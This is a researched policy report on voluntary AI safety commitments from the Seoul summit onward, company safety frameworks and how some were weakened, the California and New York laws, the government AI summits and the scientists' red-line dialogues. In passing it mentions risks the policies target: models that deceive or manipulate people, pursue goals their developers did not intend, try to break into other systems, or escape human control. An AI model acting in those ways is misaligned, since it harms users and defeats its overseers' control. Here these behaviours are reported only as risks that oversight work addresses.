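The companies in Seoul reaffirmed all eight White House themes in a single sentence, then added a more specific set of duties. The first 16 were Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, G42, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu, now called Z.ai. Nvidia, Magic, 01.AI and MiniMax joined later. According to the text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), signatories would:

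1. Assess the risks of their frontier models before release and, where appropriate, before and during training.
2. Set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless mitigated, with input from trusted parties such as their home governments, and monitor how close each model comes to them.
3. Explain how they will keep risks within those thresholds, including how they will secure unreleased model weights.
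4. Set out what they will do if a model reaches a threshold. In the extreme, they would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not reduce the risk enough.
5. Keep investing in their ability to do all this.
6. Assign people, responsibilities and resources inside the company.
7. Report publicly on implementation, unless this would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the public benefit. They should still share more detail with trusted parties.
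8. Explain how outsiders, if any, help assess the risks and the company's compliance.

Each company also had to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks by the next summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025. The Seoul commitments meet most of the four-part test for solution-building because they name the companies, specify an action and set a date. Anyone can also check whether a company has published a framework, though it is much harder to check whether the company follows it.

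The fourth duty is the most demanding, but each company sets its own thresholds. The signatories also allowed themselves to change their approach as the science developed, provided they explained the changes publicly.

### Who published a framework

Anthropic had published the first such framework in September 2023, eight months before the summit. By September 2024 only four companies had one, according to *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024). The most thorough record of what happened next comes from METR, a research organisation that introduced the idea of these frameworks and so had an interest in their success.

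| When the company published | Signatories |
|---|---|
| By September 2024 | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Magic, OpenAI |
| By about March 2025 | Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, xAI (draft only) |
| Later in 2025 | Nvidia, and xAI with a final version |
| Only a related document by December 2025 | IBM, Samsung |
| Nothing by December 2025 | 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu |

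METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed 11 frameworks shortly after the deadline, including xAI's draft, and 12 by December 2025. IBM had summarised its existing governance, and Samsung had published a policy for AI that runs on its devices. None of the three Chinese signatories had published a framework, as *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) also notes.

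At METR's last full count, the number of companies that had published a safety framework was still 12 of 20. Mistral and Z.ai had published nothing further by June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The guide that Z.ai and Concordia AI published that November came closer to a framework, but it advised developers of open-weight models in general. Mistral defended its approach in July 2026, telling Axios in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) that the institute's index penalised open models, whose users can add the safety controls they need. That is an argument against the index's standards, but Mistral had promised in Seoul to publish its own framework.

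The Midas Project, a technology watchdog, judged the original 16 companies more harshly than METR's count would suggest. Nine days after the deadline, The Midas Project (2025) reported that ten had not publicly fulfilled every part of the commitment. Meta and xAI were among them, although Meta had published a framework and xAI a draft. Six companies received an F, and the highest grade was Anthropic's B-. It found the risk thresholds vague even at companies that had published on time, but praised OpenAI, Google and Anthropic for addressing specific dangers such as biological weapons and deceptive models.

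METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) helps explain how a company could publish a framework and still fall short. All 12 frameworks included safeguards for released models and some form of accountability. Nine set thresholds based on dangerous capabilities. The other three, from Cohere, Naver and Nvidia, may still have complied, because the Seoul text also allowed thresholds based on estimated risk or on how people would use a model.

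Only eight of the frameworks gave conditions for halting development. Amazon, Cohere, Naver and xAI gave none, although all four had promised in Seoul not to develop a model whose risks they could not control. Such conditions can also be hard to apply. The Future of Life Institute complained in 2026 that it was unclear which body inside Google DeepMind could stop a release without the executives' agreement, and that OpenAI's leaders could override their own safety advisers.

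The Seoul commitments mostly don't explain why the four early publishers released their frameworks, since Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had developed the idea before the deadline gave them a reason to. For the next seven companies, the timing is good evidence that the commitments did prompt them to publish. They all released their first frameworks between September 2024 and about March 2025, although nothing about their technology required them to do so in those months. Every company on METR's list had also signed the commitments.

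Comparing signatories with other companies adds little evidence that the Seoul commitments led companies to publish frameworks. Alibaba and DeepSeek never signed, and neither had published a framework by June 2026. But the Chinese companies that did sign had not published one by the end of 2025 either, so the difference may have more to do with conditions in China than with whether a company signed. Some signatories may also have expected regulators to require a framework soon, especially in the European Union, which was drafting a code with similar duties.

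The Seoul commitments clearly reached adoption on the five-step scale, and the case that they led to it is stronger than for most AI convenings. They have not reached checked practice, because METR and the Midas Project mainly assessed what companies had published and could not observe how companies applied it.

### How companies changed their frameworks

Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, has changed most visibly. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of it, five of them since February 2026. The policy originally assigned models to safety levels, with stricter protections at each higher level. In 2023 Anthropic promised to define level 4 before it trained a model at level 3. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 under level 3 protections after its evaluators found that the model might help novices build biological weapons.

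A test result had led the company to add safeguards, which is how the framework was supposed to work. But Anthropic had not done all the preparation it had promised. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the company had not published the tests that would give warning of level 4. Anthropic replied that a revision in October 2024 had replaced the 2023 rules and that its current policy did define capability thresholds for level 4. A reader of the 2023 policy could therefore have relied on a promise the company had since rewritten.

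The larger change came in February 2026. *Anthropic ditches its core safety promise* (Duffy and Eadicicco, 2026) reported that version 3 of the policy no longer required Anthropic to pause training if a model's capabilities outstripped the company's ability to control them. The new safety roadmap contained "public goals" against which the company would grade itself, and no "hard commitments".

Anthropic argued that if responsible developers paused while careless ones continued, the world could become less safe. It had hoped its policy would start a "race to the top", with rivals competing to have better safeguards, but suggested that this had not happened. Anthropic announced the change in the same week that the Pentagon was pressing it to loosen its limits on military use, but Duffy and Eadicicco found no clear link between the two.

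The argument has some force, since a company that pauses alone may fall behind less cautious rivals. But this was also true when Anthropic made the promise, and the Seoul commitments were meant to get many companies to accept the same limit. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz credits the company with announcing the change before it broke the old rule, but argues that people had relied on the promise and that future agreements will now be harder to reach. The Seoul text let signatories change their approach if they explained why, which Anthropic did, but removing a promise to stop is hard to see as just a different approach to keeping it.

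The Future of Life Institute's index, which used evidence up to 3 June 2026, found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, like Anthropic, had weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally, in some cases by making them depend on what competitors did. The institute has campaigned for a pause since 2023, and Axios notes that several of the index's reviewers share the institute's concerns about advanced AI. The reviewers' grades are therefore open to dispute, but readers can check the changes in the companies' published policies.

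The same companies promised less about when they would stop, but they improved other parts of their frameworks. Google DeepMind extended its policy to models that manipulate people or pursue goals their developers did not intend, and to models the company uses only internally. Meta described in more detail how it identifies risks, and Anthropic committed to third-party audits. The institute linked the fuller frameworks to approaching legal deadlines in the United States and Europe.

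The companies have still delayed models when they chose to. OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 after its researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. On 30 November Anthropic announced that it had paused the general release of new advanced models and postponed the early training of its next one by six weeks. It called the postponement proactive and said that no particular safety risk had prompted it, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Both companies gave something up, but neither decision shows that the Seoul commitments worked, because the companies decided for themselves when to stop and could decide when to resume.

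### From promise to law in California

In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers to have outsiders audit their safeguards. He then convened experts to propose a different approach. Their report appeared in June 2025, and Senator Scott Wiener designed a narrower bill, SB 53, to carry out its recommendations, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, as Lima-Strong (2025) reported in *California Signed A Landmark AI Safety Law. What To Know About SB53*.

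California's SB 53 makes the central Seoul promise a legal duty. A large developer of frontier models must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework that includes its thresholds for catastrophic risk. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days and may not punish employees who reveal serious dangers. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, according to Longterm Wiki's *SB 53*.

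The evidence that the Seoul summit influenced the law is indirect. In *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Awaits Newsom's Decision*, the senator's office wrote that SB 53 "codifies these voluntary commitments", referring to promises by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to test their models and establish safety protocols. All four had signed the commitments in Seoul, but the office did not mention the summit and credited Newsom's experts with the recommendations. Legislators could have copied the idea from Anthropic's 2023 policy. The summit probably helped by making frameworks common enough that Wiener could present the law as requiring every company to do what the leading ones already did.

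The law is weaker on checking whether developers comply. In July 2025 the Assembly committee proposed that third parties audit developers every year from 2030 to see whether they followed their own protocols. The final law contains no systematic way to verify compliance, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025). The group expects enforcement to depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

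SB 53 also does little to stop a company from lowering its own standards. It requires a developer to follow its own framework but lets it decide most of what the framework says. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, and less than two months later Anthropic removed its promise to pause. California can punish a company for ignoring its current framework, but the company can avoid that by rewriting the framework first.

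### The clearer link in New York

There is better evidence from New York that the Seoul commitments mattered. Alex Bores, who sponsored the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in the State Assembly, said in June 2025 that the bill largely sought to replicate promises companies had made under Biden and at the Seoul summit, according to IAPP's *NY sends AI frontier model bill to the governor's desk*. He added that the companies' behaviour had not matched those promises, and that the bill held them to "even less than what they promised". He later said that "all the RAISE Act does is put those commitments into law", as quoted in TechRepublic's *RAISE Act*.

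Bores, the bill's sponsor, named the summit himself, which is more direct evidence than most claims of influence have. But he was also defending the bill against opponents who said it would stifle innovation, so he had a reason to present it as nothing new. In *Europe's New AI Rules Make Clear—the RAISE Act is Feasible and Necessary*, he and his Senate co-sponsor also used the EU's rules and the International AI Safety Report to argue for the bill. Seoul was therefore one source among several, though an especially useful one because the companies themselves had agreed to the commitments made there.

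Some of the companies were less keen on their promise once it was going to become law. The AI Alliance, an industry association whose members include IBM and Meta, told New York's legislative leaders that the bill would create a "reporting and compliance bureaucracy" and distract developers from existing work on risk. Both companies had promised in Seoul to publish a framework, and IBM still had not done so.

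New York enacted the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025, according to AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025). The New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* explains that large developers must write, publish and follow detailed safety plans, which must include how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. They must review the plans every year and publish a justification for any change within 30 days. Fees on developers will fund a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services to enforce the law.

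The justification rule only modestly addresses the problem of companies weakening their own policies. It would not have prevented Anthropic's change in February 2026, for which the company gave reasons anyway, but it makes a quiet change riskier. The enforcement office could matter more because its staff will be assigned to look for violations. On the five-step scale, the RAISE Act counts as adoption by a government, and a sponsor's testimony connects it to Seoul. The act could lead to checked practice if the office examines whether companies follow their plans and publishes its findings.

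### Precision, deadlines and checking

| | White House commitments, 2023 | Seoul commitments, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | Broad aims, such as protecting children, with no standard for success | Specific duties on thresholds and responses, but each company sets its own thresholds |
| Deadline | None | A published framework by the Paris summit of February 2025, but no date for most other duties |
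| Checking | No monitor, and a duty to publish under only one of eight commitments | No monitor, but a duty to report on implementation, with exceptions for risk and commercial secrets |

The Seoul deadline made the most practical difference. Wang and her colleagues had to interpret vague sentences and make 480 separate judgments to assess how well companies had kept the White House commitments. After the Paris summit opened, anyone could see which Seoul signatories had published a framework. Journalists and legislators can also understand a missing document more easily than a score of 53%.

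Precise commitments helped less than they might have, because companies could meet them with vague frameworks. Neither group of signatories appointed anyone to inspect what companies did, and the researchers who took on that job had to rely mostly on what the companies chose to publish.

A third set of promises, made at the White House on 29 September 2026, deals with this weakness more directly. President Trump signed an accord with leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The companies agreed to monitor their models for dangerous capabilities and for attempts to break into other systems. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, an internal team will check that these controls work, an independent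 auditor will assess them, and a committee of each company's board will make sure that staff fix any problems.

An outside auditor could provide evidence of what a company actually does, which the earlier promises lacked. But the auditor will report to the company's own board, so the public may never learn of a bad result. News reports of the accord mention no deadline for hiring an auditor. Trump called the accord "morally binding". It creates no new regulatory requirements, though its text says governments might later turn its steps into law. Two months later, Dario Amodei, who signed for Anthropic, asked for further measures, including mandatory testing by government agencies or outside organisations.

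## The government AI summits from Bletchley Park to New Delhi

The Seoul commitments had a deadline because governments already planned to meet again in Paris. Seoul and Paris were two of four government summits on AI, a series that began at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023 and reached New Delhi in February 2026. Each host chooses its own agenda and has no duty to continue the last host's work. The series has still produced a scientific report on AI risks and a network of government institutes that test AI models, both of which outlasted the meetings. The declarations have achieved less, and the one with the most signatories, from New Delhi, does not mention AI safety, the subject of the first summit.

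The last column of the table shows how often each declaration referred to AI safety, according to *For People, Planet, and Progress* (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026), a collection of essays from the think tank Carnegie India.

| Summit | Host | Main aim | Size | Who endorsed the declaration | References to AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | United Kingdom | Severe risks from frontier AI | About 150 people | 28 countries and the EU, including the United States and China | 15 |
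| Seoul, May 2024 | South Korea and the United Kingdom | Safety, with innovation and inclusion added | Leaders by video, ministers in person | 10 countries and the EU, but not China or India | 14 |
| Paris, February 2025 | France, with India as co-chair | Public interest, sustainability, access to infrastructure | More than 1,000 people | Nearly 60 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission, but not the United States or the United Kingdom | 6 |
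| New Delhi, February 2026 | India | Adoption, access and development | About 600,000 people | About 90 countries and international organisations, including the United States, China, Russia and the United Kingdom | 0 |

### From severe risks to investment

Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, called the first summit to discuss what frontier models might soon do if people misused them or lost control of them. China signed the Bletchley Declaration alongside the United States, which was probably the meeting's main diplomatic achievement. Governments and leading developers also agreed that states should help test the next generation of models before release.

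The Seoul summit mostly kept to this agenda. The leaders called for more safety institutes and for cooperation among them, and sixteen companies made the safety promises that the UK government called a world first. Ministers from 27 countries and the EU planned to agree by the Paris summit on thresholds at which a model's capabilities would pose severe risks. The Paris statement contained no such thresholds, and the summit series had no permanent staff to follow up on the plan.

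The agenda changed at the Paris summit, where President Emmanuel Macron announced €109 billion of investment in AI in France and the official statement dealt mainly with sustainability, human rights and inclusion. The US vice-president, JD Vance, warned that excessive European regulation could hold back innovation, and the United States did not sign the statement. The United Kingdom also refused to sign, because it thought the statement was unclear about global governance and did too little about national security.

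India then centred its summit on investment and access. Nolan (2026), in *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, reports that the electronics minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said he expected more than $200 billion for AI and related technology within two years. The two largest pledges, from the Indian conglomerates Reliance and Adani, total $210 billion, but Reliance's runs for seven years and Adani's until 2035, which is hard to reconcile with the minister's figure. Nolan also reports that the event often felt more like a trade fair than a diplomatic gathering.

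There is a fair argument for the change of subject, since most countries do not build frontier models and worry more immediately about whether they can afford computing power and whether the models work in their languages. Singh and her colleagues argue that development is a legitimate basis for global cooperation on AI and should not have to wait until safety is dealt with. But India could have added these subjects without dropping the earlier ones. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute told Nolan that people in the corridors had discussed child safety, national security and loss of control "with greater urgency than ever", yet none of it reached the official outcome.

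### The International AI Safety Report

At Bletchley, the participating governments commissioned a report on what scientists know about the risks of advanced AI. Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who had signed the Asilomar principles, agreed to lead it. Governments nominate an advisory panel that comments on drafts, but the writers decide what goes in. The British government provides the secretariat. The report summarises the evidence and experts' disagreements but does not recommend policies.

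An interim edition of the International AI Safety Report, written by 75 experts, came out just before the Seoul summit. The first full edition followed in January 2025, shortly before the Paris summit, with nearly 100 contributors and a panel from 30 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN. It grouped the risks of AI into malicious use, malfunctions and wider effects on society, such as job losses. Yoshua Bengio's team published two shorter updates in October and November 2025 because a yearly report could not keep up with the technology. The second full edition appeared in February 2026, about two weeks before the New Delhi summit, without the backing of the United States.

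The evidence that governments used the report is mainly citations, such as those in the Singapore Consensus and by the sponsors of New York's RAISE Act. The report was written for readers like these, but both groups had other sources, and a legislator who already wants a law will look for a respectable report to support it. Stronger evidence would be a regulator changing the list of risks it covers and citing the report as the reason.

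The report had no visible influence on the New Delhi declaration, which does not mention it. It counts as a document on the five-step scale, though its link to the summit is unusually clear because governments commissioned it at Bletchley Park.

### The safety institutes and their network

The United Kingdom and the United States announced AI safety institutes around the time of the Bletchley summit. Japan, Singapore and others followed, in what Singh and her colleagues call the "Bletchley effect". The summit may have influenced the timing of the institutes more than the idea for them, since the British institute grew out of a taskforce the government had set up months earlier.

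In Seoul, governments agreed to link the institutes in a network. It first met in San Francisco in November 2024, with members from Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Its members have run at least three rounds of joint tests.

| Results published | What the institutes tested | What they learned |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, on general knowledge, several languages and whether it invented facts | Small differences in how each institute set up a test could change the result |
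| June 2025 | Two open-weight models in ten languages, including Telugu, Farsi and Kiswahili | Safeguards were often somewhat weaker outside English, and people still needed to check automated grading |
| July 2025 | AI agents, on leaking sensitive information, fraud and cyberattacks | Testers need to examine the steps an agent takes as well as its final answer |

These exercises improved the institutes' methods. They did not decide whether a company could release a model, and the findings bound nobody.

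Individual institutes carried out the testing that governments and companies had agreed on at Bletchley. In late 2024 the British and American institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before their release, then published the results. This was a limited outside check on the companies, since the institutes examined the models themselves and not just the companies' paperwork. But the companies took part voluntarily, and the institutes could not block a release.

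Governments soon changed the institutes' purpose. Days after the Paris summit, the United Kingdom renamed its body the AI Security Institute and said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. In June 2025, the United States turned its institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which prioritizes national security and, according to Singh and her colleagues, takes a more pro-innovation approach. That December, the network dropped "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

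In one respect, the British and American bodies have changed less than their new names suggest. They now emphasise cyberattacks and biological weapons, which were already among the severe risks that worried governments at Bletchley. The clearer loss is the work on bias, which matters to people whom AI systems already treat unfairly. A future government could narrow the mandates again because the summits created no shared rules about what an institute must test.

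### What governments agreed in New Delhi

The declaration of the AI Impact Summit (2026) covers seven subjects, from workers' skills to energy use, and requires almost nothing of its signatories. It uses the word "voluntary" ten times. For most of the initiatives it lists, the signatories only "take note" of something the summit's working groups produced.

Counts of the signatories vary because some countries joined late. The Free Press Journal's *Global AI Cooperation Strengthens As 91 Nations Endorse New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reported that the total was 88 at first and reached 91 when Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala joined. Singh and her colleagues give 92. Far fewer endorsed the working groups' more specific texts, which were also voluntary. Twenty-five countries and international organisations supported the Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI, which promotes access to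 computing power, data and open models. According to CPPR's *India AI Summit*, 24 countries supported a set of principles on retraining workers.

The declaration still addressed safety, but in a weaker form. One working group had proposed an "AI Safety Commons", a shared collection of tools for testing AI systems, particularly in poorer countries. The declaration renamed it the "Trusted AI Commons". DGA Group's *AI Impact Summit Raises India’s Profile in Global AI Landscape* (2026) treats the renaming and the EU's support for only some provisions as signs of unresolved disagreement over global AI governance.

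The United States signed this time, unlike in Paris, but that did not mean it had accepted international oversight. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, rejected centralised governance of AI in his summit speech and encouraged other countries to build their own systems on American technology. Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* (2026) infers that the United States may support voluntary cooperation while opposing formal global structures.

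The most tangible result by late 2026 was the Global AI Impact Commons, an online collection of more than 80 examples of AI projects. One entry describes Adalat AI, a system used in Indian courtrooms that its developers are also piloting in Africa. The entry lists the money, staff and technology needed, so another government can judge whether to copy it. However, Adalat AI existed before the Commons recorded it, and no one has shown that a government adopted a system because of an entry there. Singh's collection warns that the Commons could become an unreliable archive without permanent funding and staff, and suggests adding projects that failed.

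The declaration sets no date for reviewing any of these initiatives. Many were still at an early stage in March 2026, according to *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits* (Hickok, Mohan and colleagues, 2026).

### What companies promised in New Delhi

Thirteen developers signed the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and the Indian company Sarvam AI. They promised to publish statistics by the next summit on how people use their systems, based on anonymised data, to help governments understand the effects on jobs and productivity. They also promised to improve how they test models in different languages and cultures, especially those that existing tests cover poorly.

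The promise on usage data does fairly well on the four-part test from the first section. It names the companies, an action and a deadline, and anyone can check whether a company has published something. The promise on languages is looser. According to The Indian Express' *At India AI Summit, tech cos pledge to evaluate AI* (2026), companies need to test only some languages and can choose the tools, benchmarks and AI systems. The article mentions no deadline.

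By late 2026 the deadline for the usage statistics had not arrived, and neither the companies nor the Indian government appears to have published a joint progress report. The Asia Group's *The Big Picture* (2026) predicted that companies would report through existing channels such as the Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework, a voluntary questionnaire that came out of G7 talks. Individual companies may have done more without linking it to the New Delhi summit.

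Some signatories were already doing this kind of work. Anthropic had published usage reports before the summit. In New Delhi, it also announced evaluations suited to local needs with three Indian organisations, including Adalat AI, and these evaluations must have been in preparation for some time. A company in this position can keep much of its promise by carrying on as before. It will be clearer that the commitments made a difference if a signatory publishes usage data for the first time before the next summit.

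A promise to test more languages could also produce poor tests. Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All* that many languages with millions of speakers appear in only one benchmark. Translating an English test does not solve the problem. A health test written for Western users, for example, may leave out questions that Indian patients would ask about tuberculosis, which is common in India. Bhatia and colleagues recommend involving local experts from the start, and cite Samiksha, a set of tests that Microsoft and the Collective Intelligence Project developed with Indian community health workers. They also want evaluators to be independent of the companies and results to be published regularly. The New Delhi commitments, as The Indian Express describes them, leave both to the companies' discretion.

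### Civil society at the summits

Civil-society groups had little access to the Bletchley Park summit. Before it began, more than 100 organisations and individuals, including trade unions, signed an open letter calling it a missed opportunity because the people most affected by AI had so little part in it. In Seoul, leaders met by video with the heads of international organisations and companies, and some academics and civil-society representatives joined the ministers' talks the next day.

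France gave outside groups a more formal role by setting up a steering committee and working groups with members from different sectors. Hickok and her colleagues found, however, that these groups' influence varied and that access to the main summit remained restricted.

New Delhi was the most open of the four summits. The Indian government created working groups and expert groups, accredited events in the months beforehand, and included civil-society sessions in the main programme. Members of the public could attend. But the organisers did not admit civil society on the day Prime Minister Narendra Modi spoke to heads of state and senior executives. Leaders and ministers also held a working session that day, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland to host 2027 world summit on artificial intelligence* (2026). Campaigners therefore could not use that day to talk to the people with the most power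 to act on their proposals.

Hickok and her colleagues call this a "participation paradox": organisers increasingly invite civil-society groups to speak on panels but rarely let them help set the agenda or make decisions. All four writers work for the Global Network Initiative or a research centre at National Law University Delhi. The two organisations ran their own event during the summit and want a larger role in future ones, so the writers have an interest in the argument, but that doesn't cast much doubt on their account of who could enter the hall.

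The language-testing promise is a partial exception. Bhatia and her colleagues attribute it to years of research and lobbying by researchers and civil-society advocates, so outsiders may have influenced at least one result. It is difficult to tell how much their sessions at the summit added.

### Why promises get lost between summits

Critics blame the way governments run the series. It has no permanent secretariat, so each host must build its own organisation and can ignore what came before. Nobody is responsible for tracking promises from one summit to the next, and there is no defined route for the conclusions of a consultation or working group to reach the final declaration. Hickok and her colleagues argue that campaigners must therefore keep reacting to each new host's plans, often at short notice. The Oxford Martin School's *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (2026) similarly finds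 that informal governance and host-driven agendas limit the summits' long-term effect on policy.

Even the order of hosts has been unclear. In February 2026, the Swiss president referred to the United Arab Emirates as the 2028 host. In March, Hickok and her colleagues called this unconfirmed. By June, Swiss officials said only that the Emirates and Japan had expressed interest in hosting future summits, according to Global Network Initiative's *Collective Stewardship* (2026).

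Defenders of the loose format reply that the summits were meant to produce practical results, such as the British safety institute and the philanthropic money pledged in Paris, rather than binding rules, as DFRLab's *From Delhi to Geneva, what’s next for AI governance?* (2026) explains. Informal meetings can also move quickly. The interim International AI Safety Report came out about six months after governments commissioned it, whereas a treaty can take years to negotiate. Voluntary texts also attract more countries. The Asia Group, a consultancy, credits New Delhi's non-binding approach with making it easier for very different governments to take part. Given what Kratsios said, a stronger declaration would probably have lost the United States' support.

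This is a good reason not to wait for a treaty, but it doesn't explain why nobody keeps track of the voluntary promises. A host could publish a list of what each government and company had agreed to do without making any of it binding. The number of signatures is also a poor measure of success when signing requires so little. The two lasting products depended on staff paid by the United Kingdom, who ran its institute and supported Bengio's writers. Both products continued after the United Kingdom handed over the summit series.

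Speed and informality have another drawback. The New Delhi declaration does not mention the UN's new scientific panel on AI or its Global Dialogue, then only months away, although both address many of the same issues. DFRLab sees this as a sign that governments are building parallel processes that may never connect.

### Plans for Geneva in 2027

Switzerland will host the fifth summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, under the theme "Bridging Innovation and Trust". *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), an announcement from the Swiss communications office OFCOM, lists two priorities, using AI for prosperity and ensuring its "trustworthy, responsible and safe use". The official aims therefore mention safety again. Fabiola Gianotti, who led the physics laboratory CERN from 2016 to 2025, will help shape the programme and its possible outcomes.

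The Geneva summit will be held back-to-back with AI for Good, a yearly UN event on uses of AI, as NDTV's *Geneva To Host Global AI Summit In June 2027, Switzerland Unveils Agenda* (2026) reports. The Swiss government expects to spend about 6 million francs and says sponsors will not have undue influence, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland sets out stall for 2027 AI Summit*.

Preparations for the 2027 Geneva summit have been more open than those for the first summits. In April 2026 two Swiss organisations held an invitation-only roundtable and accepted written proposals from anyone, then reported to the government, according to Digital Watch's *Report on Geneva 2027 AI Summit preparations available* (2026). In May OFCOM co-hosted an online workshop with the Global Network Initiative and the Delhi research centre. More than 65 people from five regions took part.

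Many of their requests were practical, such as money for travel and help with visas. They also asked for a formal role in setting the agenda and an explanation of how the organisers used their suggestions. They proposed a public register of promises that would list who was responsible for each one and the deadline, with reviews between summits and some independent monitoring. Some participants favoured annual reviews like those of the Global Network Initiative but accepted that a simple tracker was more realistic.

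OFCOM told the workshop that it wanted more continuity between summits and was considering how to make the series permanent without duplicating the UN's work. In July, Albert Rosti, a member of the Swiss government, spoke of creating stable processes for international dialogue. But the plans OFCOM published in August included no secretariat, register or review of earlier promises, and there is no sign that governments had agreed on any follow-up mechanism by late 2026.

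A week after the New Delhi summit, Partnership on AI promised in *Building Momentum* to track what governments and companies had agreed at all four summits and how far they had carried it out. Its Global AI Progress Hub is meant to do this work, which will require closer reading of the texts than the post shows. The post says the New Delhi declaration emphasises usage data and multilingual models, but those points come from the companies' commitments, not the declaration.

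All 13 companies promised to publish usage statistics by the next summit, so the Swiss hosts could easily start by listing in June 2027 which ones had.

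## The scientists' dialogues and the call for AI red lines

As the government summits moved from safety towards investment, a group of Western and Chinese scientists kept meeting to discuss how people might lose control of AI. In Beijing in March 2024 they proposed five red lines, a more specific list of prohibitions than any summit has adopted. A wider campaign later asked governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026. By early December governments had not done so, and President Trump had announced "joint guardrails" with China without saying what they were.

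### What scientists can do that diplomats cannot

Diplomats negotiate under instructions. If a diplomat suggests a concession, the other side may treat it as an offer and politicians at home may see it as weakness. Scientists in a Track II dialogue can try out an idea without committing anyone, and they can keep meeting when relations between their governments are bad. They can also work on the technical questions a treaty depends on, such as whether one country could detect another's cheating. But they can't sign anything for their country, so their proposals matter only if somebody in government takes them up.

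The usual model for these dialogues is the Pugwash conferences on nuclear weapons. In 1955 Albert Einstein and the philosopher Bertrand Russell called on scientists from both sides of the Cold War to meet, and about thirty did so in Pugwash, Nova Scotia, two years later. In *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, Gardels credits the conferences with influencing the Partial Test Ban Treaty, the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and the conventions on chemical and biological weapons. Pugwash won a share of the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize. Gardels co-founded the Berggruen Institute, which hosted one of the AI dialogues he compares with Pugwash, so he has an interest in the comparison.

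The history of the test ban supports a more modest claim, that scientists' ideas can reach the top of a government within months. At a Pugwash meeting in London in September 1962, American and Soviet scientists proposed sealed, automatic seismic stations that could detect underground nuclear tests. That December, in a letter to President Kennedy, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered to accept a few such stations. But the two sides never agreed on inspections, and the treaty they signed in 1963 still allowed underground tests, so it did not need the stations. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista argues in *Unarmed Forces* (1999) that such contacts did change Soviet policy, and that their influence depended heavily on whether scientists could reach the leadership.

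### Four meetings between 2023 and 2025

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) are partly modelled on the Pugwash conferences. Four scientists convened the first one: Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of Baidu now at Tsinghua. According to IDAIS, the Safe AI Forum supports the dialogues and takes no money from corporate AI laboratories.

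| Meeting | Some of the participants and signatories | What they asked for | Who received it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ditchley Park, Oxfordshire, 31 October 2023 | The four conveners, Max Tegmark, an OECD official | Coordinated research and policy to prevent unacceptable risks | Nobody named, though the Bletchley summit opened the next day |
| Beijing, 10–11 March 2024 | Bengio, Yao, Geoffrey Hinton, the head of Zhipu AI | Five red lines and a plan to enforce them | Unnamed senior Chinese officials, and chief executives including Kai-Fu Lee of 01.AI |
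| Venice, 5–8 September 2024 | The four conveners, staff of Anthropic, Zhipu AI and Singapore's IMDA | An international safety body, proof of safety from developers, research on verification | Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, and unnamed policymakers |
| Shanghai, 22–25 July 2025 | Hinton, Yao, Russell, the director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory | Mandatory safety tests, red lines that outsiders can verify, systems designed to be safe from the start | Unnamed senior Chinese officials and technology executives |

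IDAIS had listed no further meeting by July 2026.

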